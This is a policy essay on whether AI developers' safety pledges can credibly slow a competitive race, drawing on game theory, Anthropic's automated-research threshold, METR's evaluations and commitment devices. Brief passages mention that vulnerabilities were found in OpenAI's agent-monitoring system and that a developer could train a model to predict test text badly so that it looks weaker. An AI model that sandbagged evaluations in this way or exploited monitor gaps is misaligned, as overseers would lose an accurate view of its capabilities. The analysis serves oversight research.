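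The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it is wider when each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits. Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard rise with distance above the safety threshold; a kind of average called the effective hazard then replaces λ. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, it may come too late. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the firms race anyway, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much profit and involve too much danger in the meantime.

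### Where could a pledge tip the balance?

Fudenberg and Koh do not study public pledges of restraint, but one can infer from their result that a pledge could matter most when the hazard is intermediate. At a low hazard, firms would race anyway, and at a high hazard they have good reasons to slow down without a pledge. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, and a pledge, if believed, could move both from racing to pacing.

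Slowing down alone is not enough to bring permanent safety. In one of the paper's numerical examples from the middle region, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The firm gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. The slowdown provides a short period of safety, but the firm loses its lead. If the rival would also pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

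The effect of a pledge also depends on whether it is conditional on what the rival does. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so neither firm can gain by breaking away. A firm that bound itself to pace forever, whatever the rival did, would give up this response. The table extends the formulas above to show what the rival would then do, using the same numbers (α = 0.3, β = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3) and assuming that each firm chooses one speed for good.

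| Hazard | Both pace | One paces and the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (low) | 5 each | 3.33 for the pacer, 10 for the racer | 6.67 each |
| 0.12 (middle) | 5 each | 2.70 for the pacer, 5.88 for the racer | 4.55 each |
| 0.20 (high) | 5 each | 2.22 for the pacer, 4 for the racer | 3.33 each |

At the middle hazard, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The rival of a firm that is sure to pace gets 5.88 by racing and 5 by pacing, so it races. At the high hazard, it is a stag hunt, and the rival paces. The game changes exactly at the upper cutoff of 0.15. An unconditional pledge would therefore sway the rival only above that cutoff, where firms need it least. In the middle region, a pledge can sway the rival only if its maker remains free to race when the rival does.

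The game in this model is never chicken, because the danger depends only on the frontier. If one firm races, holding back does not make the other any safer.

These figures are also based on restraint that lasts forever. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development by several weeks, and a delay that short would change a rival's calculations far less.

### Timing and hidden progress

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger ends when both firms have stopped. A firm whose rival has stopped compares the proportional gain in its own profits from a little more progress with the hazard of making that progress. When the two firms are level and the hazard is at least as large as the gain, a firm that visibly stops makes the other stop immediately. But if a firm stops earlier, while progress is still worth the risk, the other continues alone and builds up a lead, so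 a pledge can fail because it takes effect too soon.

This result depends on each firm seeing at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops first loses ground before its rival responds. If they learn of it sooner, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like to be the second to stop. Both firms also race to disaster if each thinks the other is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, even though both would have been willing to stop.

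Hidden progress causes a similar problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Suppose that a firm's internal capabilities become visible, and start to affect profits and danger, only when it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can then build up a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint pacing is impossible in the low region however short the lag, possible in the middle region only if the lag is short enough, and possible above the upper cutoff with any lag. With the numbers used above, the longest lag that allows joint pacing is about 2.4 years at a hazard of 0.12 a year, but only about 1.1 years at a hazard of 0.11. These figures show how quickly the longest workable lag shrinks near the lower cutoff, though real developers differ too much from the model to treat them as forecasts. Firms could therefore benefit from committing to reveal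 their internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

### How much can one lab achieve?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan estimates the effect of one lab's restraint in a model with three competing labs. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Reaching the second kind of AI earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of every lab.

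When the three labs race, each devotes 50% of its computing power to this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%. Gan then binds only one lab and works out how the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk if one lab restrains itself | Catastrophe risk if all follow the same rule | Part of the common rule's gain |
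|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Near-total restraint by one lab moves its rivals from 50% to 35% and cuts the risk from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained lab. Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the total hazard when all three choose the same share. Under Gan's formula, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals stayed at 50%, so their slowdown accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points.

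The slowdown does little because research speed falls much less than the computing power devoted to research. Cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to 25% delays a lab's arrival only from 18 to about 22 months, partly because total computing power keeps growing.

The rivals slow down only because of the assumed size of the prize. When one lab drops back, each rival's chance of winning rises from one third to almost one half. The contest is then closer to even, so a small lead changes the odds more, which encourages speed. But each rival also has a larger expected payoff, so the same improvement in its odds is worth less relative to what it could lose in a catastrophe.

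Gan sets the prize at three times the value that each lab has without it. With a prize of this size, the two effects exactly cancel for a small act of restraint, and the second is slightly stronger for a large one. If the prize were smaller, the rivals of a slightly restrained lab would speed up. With only two labs, a prize of any size makes the rival slow down a little, but with four, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times the value each lab has without it. Restraint is therefore more likely to be a substitute when there are more labs.

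The figures also depend on several other assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50% on research. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk. In the model, labs cannot watch each other and adjust as they go, so it excludes the reciprocal pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study. The result also depends heavily on how much an early arrival is worth. If speed did not affect the chance of winning the prize, each lab would choose a research share of only 0.33% even without a common rule.

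Gan's model also differs from those of Fudenberg and Koh on whether one lab's restraint improves safety if nobody follows. In Gan's model, every lab adds its own danger, so a lab that slows down always reduces the total. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, danger depends only on the frontier, so slowing down doesn't help while an equal rival races. Gan's assumption seems better for accidents or thefts that could happen at any lab with a dangerous model, and Fudenberg and Koh's for a disaster that strikes when someone first crosses an unknown line. A lab worried mainly about accidents has a reason to keep its pledge even if it doesn't expect to influence its rivals.

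### Can a bigger catastrophe make restraint more likely?

In the models above, greater danger makes restraint more attractive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a different conclusion about a race to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs both players *D*. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

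- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however severe the catastrophe.

Suppose π is one half, *V* is 60, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. The leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −50, so each player wants to deploy first, even at an expected loss. If *D* doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −80 and −100, but the advantage of leading is still 20. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows with *D* because a larger catastrophe makes more deployments unprofitable without making players less likely to deploy.

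The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player does not. Tan defends this assumption by saying the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players decide beforehand whether to cooperate. In that model, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

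A pledge could make Tan's assumption false. If one player could bind itself never to deploy, the other would no longer have to choose between −30 and −50. It would wait and get 0, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its choice. Extending Tan's example this way makes it a stag hunt, in which a believed pledge has a large effect. But the pledge has to remove the fear that someone else will deploy. A pause of a few months would not do that, nor would a pledge by one developer out of many.

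Tan also shows how safety concerns can speed up a race. If a player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, it expects leading to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With *D* at 100, this adds 10 to the value of going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe. A developer that believes its rivals are careless may therefore be reluctant to make a pledge that lets them lead. A pledge from a developer with a reputation for carelessness might reassure its rivals more than one from a developer they already trust.

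### How people and language models respond to a rival

People may not play as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

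The data did not support the two researchers' main hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 people and found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For a player who had just played Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of playing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker.

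This looks like a strategic complement, since the players' choices tended to match. The payoffs within a round do not explain it, because Unsafe paid 1.4 more than Safe whatever the opponent did. The players may have been trying to keep up in the race for the prize, or reciprocating. But earlier events in a race influence both players, so the pattern does not prove that one player's move caused the other's. A player's Unsafe choices also endangered only that player, so the experiment does not test the shared danger on which the models by Fudenberg and Koh, Gan and Tan depend.

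In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among seven language models, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

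It is doubtful that such choices are strategic. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but their play is weak evidence of how a company would react to a competitor. Neither experiment let players announce a policy or bind themselves to one, so both show reactions to a rival's conduct, not to its pledges.

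## Can rivals tell whether a threshold has been crossed and the pledge kept?

A rival that cannot see what a developer does will choose the same speed whether the developer keeps its pledge or breaks it. A pledge therefore restricts only its maker if nobody else can observe whether it is kept. With a self-triggered pledge, outsiders have to find out whether the developer's model has crossed the threshold and whether the developer then did what it promised. If the developer carries on, they cannot easily tell whether its model is still below the threshold or the developer has broken its pledge.

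### How much does a little doubt matter?

Rivals usually see some evidence of what a developer is doing, such as product releases, test scores and rumours from staff who change jobs. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what the other side sees can destroy the advantage of moving first.

An example shows why. The developer has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, and the rival has those of the stag hunt.

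| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | Developer 3, rival 3 | Developer 0, rival 2 |
| Developer races | Developer 4, rival 0 | Developer 1, rival 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gets 1 more by racing than by restraining itself, while the rival does best by matching the developer. If the developer moves first and the rival sees its choice perfectly, the developer restrains itself, because the rival will then do the same and each will get 3. If the developer raced, the rival would race too, and the developer would get 1.

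Now suppose the rival receives a report on the developer's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the rival is sure that the developer will restrain itself, it treats any report of racing as a mistake and restrains itself regardless of the report. But then the developer can get 4 instead of 3 by racing, so certain restraint is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player chooses at random, is for both to race. Each then gets 1, and the rival dismisses any report of restraint as an error.

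Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, the developer restrains itself with 99% probability. The rival restrains itself after every report of restraint and after 66% of reports of racing. A report of racing is as likely to be false as true, so the rival expects a payoff of 1.5 from either choice and is willing to choose at random. The risk that the rival will race is just large enough to cancel the developer's gain from cheating. The developer expects a payoff of 2.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

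The same calculation shows what happens as the reports get worse:

| Reports that are right | Chance that the developer restrains itself | Chance that the rival restrains itself after a report of racing | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 66% | 2.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 58% | 2.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 2.67 |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 2.25 |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The value of moving first shrinks gradually as the reports become less accurate, until they are right only two thirds of the time. Below that, cheating is profitable even if the rival always believes the reports, and both players race. Both players racing is also an equilibrium at every other level of noise in the table, so the outcome depends partly on which equilibrium the players expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two theories of how players settle on an equilibrium, and together these select the favourable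 one.

Later research mostly supports their reply. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that with several leaders and followers, at least one outcome of the game without noise generally remains when a little noise is added. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in how well the second player could see the first player's move. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts.

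Checking can also be expensive. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in standard models where firms compete on price or quantity, even a small cost of observing the leader's move leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if that move were invisible. A rival that is already sure what the developer did will not pay to check, and a developer that expects no check has no reason to keep its pledge. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the second player can pay to observe the first more precisely.

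In the two-choice example, occasional checks are enough. Suppose a perfect check lowers the rival's payoff by 0.05. In one equilibrium, the developer restrains itself 95% of the time, while the rival checks a third of the time and otherwise restrains itself without checking. Racing earns the developer 1 if the rival checks and 4 if it doesn't. That averages 3, no more than the developer gets from restraint. But AI developers choose how fast to go, not just whether to race, so the more pessimistic models may fit them better.

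Bagwell's problem arises because the developer would rather race if it could do so unnoticed. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is greater than the 1 the developer gains, it will restrain itself anyway, and a rival that knows about the penalty doesn't need to watch. But somebody must discover the breach before the penalty can be imposed. If only one breach in four is discovered, the penalty has to be more than 4.

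### Bright lines and small steps

Schelling's answer to poor observation was to choose limits that are easy to recognise. In *Arms and Influence*, he compared a wartime rule of "no gas" with one of "some gas". "Some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, and enemies who can hardly talk to each other are unlikely to arrive at the same answers. "No gas" is simple enough for both sides to agree on without negotiating, and a breach is obvious.

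A limit on something that grows gradually lacks this clarity, which allows the small steps Schelling warned about. In one of his examples, a parent tells a child to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon the parent is asking the child not to swim out of sight.

The political scientist Dan Altman argues that states can exploit a red line if it is arbitrary, imprecise or incomplete, or if nobody can verify a violation. *Advancing without Attacking* (Altman, 2018) applies this to the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949. The Soviet Union closed the land and water routes to the western part of the city without attacking anyone, and the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade. Each side looked for moves that the other would not start a war to stop. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman counted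 more than a hundred seizures of territory since 1918, but only about a dozen cases in which a publicly declared threat made a state hand territory over. States that wanted land usually seized a piece they expected to keep without a war, and left the other side to decide whether to fight for it.

These states were testing somebody else's red line, whereas an AI developer with a self-triggered pledge draws the line, moves towards it and judges whether it has crossed it. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, there may never be an obvious moment to stop. A pledge not to release a model is clear and competitors can check it, but they can't learn from it what the developer is doing with the model internally. The thresholds most important to competitors, such as how much AI speeds up research, are matters of degree.

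### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates the problem. It addresses the concern that AI might speed up its own development so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready for them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic defines this as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' normal progress. For example, if the computing power and efficiency behind a model normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold in a year at the doubled rate.

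Replacing the whole research staff is a fairly clear but distant line. A doubling in the rate of progress is much harder to recognise, because somebody has to decide what the normal rate is. In April, Anthropic's baseline was the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, added a second baseline, the fastest rate Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both baselines to cross the threshold.

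The choice of baseline can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 0.6 times its fastest past rate without AI, and that AI raises it to 1.2 times that rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which meets the threshold under the April baseline but is far short of twice the fastest past rate. Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing the baseline, saying that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady instead of accelerating further. It also changed the condition that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, and now requires that it "seems likely to lead" to it.

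Both changes made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is plausible, since the April definition could count steady progress as a dramatic acceleration. But a competitor could also suspect that Anthropic had changed the threshold because its models were approaching it, and had no way to tell which explanation was right.

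Crossing the threshold would not have given competitors an obvious sign either. Under the July policy, Anthropic has to pause at this threshold only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Its other plans include ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and public reports on risk. Competitors can read the reports but cannot see whether the logs are complete.

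### What could a rival have inferred in 2026?

In the spring, a rival had reason to think the threshold was still some way off, though not mainly because of what Anthropic had published. In a February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

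In June, Anthropic disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. A rival could infer that AI had changed the work a great deal, but not that progress had doubled, because more code does not bring a proportional improvement in models. Anthropic also distinguishes researchers' productivity from the rate of progress in its policy.

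In August, Anthropic's public report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was compatible with these numbers, but a competitor could easily have read it as meaning 1.3.

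In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Competitors learned in November that Anthropic might have reached the threshold in July, a week after it revised its definition.

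Rivals could not have learned this by testing Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once but was otherwise no faster than before. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind can make it impossible for two firms to slow down together.

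The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On an index of many tests, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

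Anthropic's threshold of 2 falls in the middle of most of these ranges, so even a team with months of access could not be sure whether the company had crossed it, though the team could tell that something had changed.

Readers also disagreed about what the evidence meant. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version.

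On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This was consistent with its policy, which had covered progress that the company would "observe or expect" since at least April. But outsiders can check an expected doubling even less easily than an observed one, because it depends on forecasts rather than on test scores that an evaluator can examine. Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence that it did not let METR describe publicly.

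A rival could infer on 10 November that Anthropic expected rapid progress and was willing to tell investors so, but not that Anthropic would slow down. If developers hear that a competitor has crossed a threshold but see no restraint, they learn mainly that the competitor is doing well, which may be a reason to speed up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One remedy is to give an independent evaluator access to information that competitors cannot see. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Without their work, outsiders would have had little more than Anthropic's own account.

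But Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would best convince a competitor of Anthropic's speed might also help that competitor catch up. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by publishing a conclusion and keeping the details secret, though the competitor then has to trust the evaluator instead of Anthropic.

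There are good reasons to trust METR, but also some reasons for caution. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Because METR works only by invitation, it has a reason to soften its criticism.

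METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. For a rival, this may be the most serious gap. Such a check would be particularly useful for a pledge to slow down, because it is easier to establish how a company used its chips than whether a model caused the pace of research to double. People could still disagree about which projects count as safety work.

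Evaluators can also examine a company's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A single visit shows only what the safeguards were like at the time, so a pledge meant to last for years needs repeated visits, ideally at times the company doesn't choose. In the numerical example, checking a third of the time was enough to remove the gain from cheating, but only because the developer didn't know when the check would come.

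Anthropic's July policy partly addresses this. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the missing parts and comment publicly. Anthropic may withhold material from this reviewer only for legal reasons. It also promises to have an outside party review about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures.

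The weak point is again that Anthropic itself decides whether the requirement applies. The company must first conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, and its leaders must judge that the missing information matters. Because Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models, a competitor could reasonably wonder whether any current model counts. Outside review would be more useful to competitors if it started on a fixed date, regardless of what the company thought of its own models.

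### A number that every company could report

Another remedy is for rivals to use a common measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10.

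This has some of the simplicity that Schelling wanted. An evaluator could run every company's model on the same hidden text and publish one number for each, without revealing how the models were trained. Nobody would need to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. The companies would still have to agree on the text and on how to compare models that divide words into pieces differently, but those are technical questions whose answers can be checked.

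Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, which can make it much better at programming, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

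If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity would be an incomplete red line in Dan Altman's sense, because a company could stop at the limit and still make its models more capable by another route, much as the Western powers flew over the Berlin blockade. It might also train a model to predict the test text badly so that it looks weaker than it is. Keeping the test text secret would make this harder but not impossible, because the company could make the model worse at predicting text in general while preserving its skill at useful tasks.

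Still, Anthropic published its perplexity figures within four days of the proposal but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. A crude number that companies will share may be more useful to a rival than a better measure they keep secret. The rival could at least use it to detect a large jump in one of the main ingredients of progress.

The crude number would need support from capability tests whose questions an evaluator keeps secret. Such tests are getting harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and METR noted that Anthropic's models were already close to the top scores on many of the company's benchmarks. A test can no longer show how much better the next model is once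 the current one gets nearly everything right.

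## What makes a public pledge hard to take back?

A rival that can see everything a developer does today still has to guess what the developer will do next year, when a stronger model is ready but its safeguards are not. The developer may be sincere now and still change its mind then, depending largely on what it would lose by breaking its pledge.

### Schelling's devices and their AI versions

Part of Schelling's 1956 essay lists ways to give up a choice. The most thorough is to remove the option physically. A bank puts a time lock on its vault, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the staff. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock.

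An AI developer could do something similar by using chips that refuse to run a large training job without a key held by an outsider, or by leasing out its computing power for the length of a pause. Deleting a dangerous model is a weaker commitment, because a company that has trained a model once can train it again. No frontier developer is known to have given up its ability to train models in this way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses related devices for the United States government, which might want to convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper includes hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, but classes escrow arrangements among the more speculative ideas.

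A party can also commit itself by handing the decision to somebody else. Schelling imagined a buyer's agent whose board has authorised a price of $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent cannot pay more even if the seller holds out. Delegation can also work because the agent has different incentives from the person it acts for. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for later cases.

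For a developer, this would mean giving a veto to someone who doesn't profit from releasing the model. At OpenAI, management can overrule the safety group. Anthropic goes somewhat further. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic stock, can also demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can criticise a decision but cannot stop it.

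No outsider in California has such a veto either. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a state law that creates government-approved auditors but doesn't require developers to use them. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations within two months on compulsory verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown.

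A pledge is harder to take back if its maker has contracted to pay a third party for breaking it. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay too much. The third party may agree to cancel the bet, so Schelling suggested betting with too many people to negotiate with, or with a specialised firm whose business depended on never renegotiating. A developer could similarly contract to pay a hundred universities a large sum if it trained a model past its threshold without safeguards certified by an evaluator. No frontier developer is known to have done so. Courts in common-law countries might not enforce such a contract, because they tend to reject penalties far out of proportion to the other side's interest in the contract. Anthropic's scaling officer reviews major contracts for consistency with its policy, which may prevent a contract from undermining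 the pledge but does not turn the pledge into a contract.

That leaves reputation, which every developer stakes to some extent when it publishes a framework. Schelling pointed out that staking a reputation works only if both the pledge and the outcome become known. He also described how union leaders stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than they had demanded. A developer that recruits people by advertising its safety policy may unintentionally put its leaders in a similar position.

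Anthropic has several rules that make a breach more likely to become known. It shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of violations, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress.

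A pledge backed by reputation leaves room for argument about whether the speaker has broken it. Schelling noted that someone who wants to give way needs an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept. Technical thresholds provide many opportunities for reinterpretation, as Anthropic's July change to its threshold for automated research illustrates.

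### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, so that it suffers a political loss, which Fearon called an audience cost, only if it later backs down. Or it can sink costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, which it incurs at once whatever happens later. For a company, the audience includes staff, customers and investors as well as voters.

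An example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a rival will slow down if it expects a developer to keep its pledge. The slowdown is worth 6 to a cautious developer, which fears an accident, and 3 to a reckless one. The reckless developer can gain another 2 by secretly breaking the pledge after the rival slows down. The rival cannot tell which kind of developer it faces.

To prove its sincerity by sinking costs, the developer has to spend more than 5. If less were enough, the reckless developer would spend it too, collect 3 + 2 and break its pledge. The cautious developer still gains by spending slightly more than 5, but it keeps less than 1 of the benefit. If a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the pledge ties the developer's hands instead, even the reckless developer keeps the pledge. The cautious developer then spends nothing and gains the full 6, and the rival no longer needs to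 know which kind of developer it is dealing with.

Sunk costs are evidence about a developer's intentions, but they do not change its incentives afterwards. The money a developer has spent on tests, or the sales it has lost through a delay, are gone whether or not it keeps its next promise. A published threshold backed by a serious penalty would change those incentives.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two types of cost. Installment costs fall due over time, like the computing power a developer spends on monitoring its models. The speaker pays reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them by following through. An expensive secure data centre might be an example if it is useful mainly to a developer that keeps its security promises. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a statement more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs could do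 so when costs were low.

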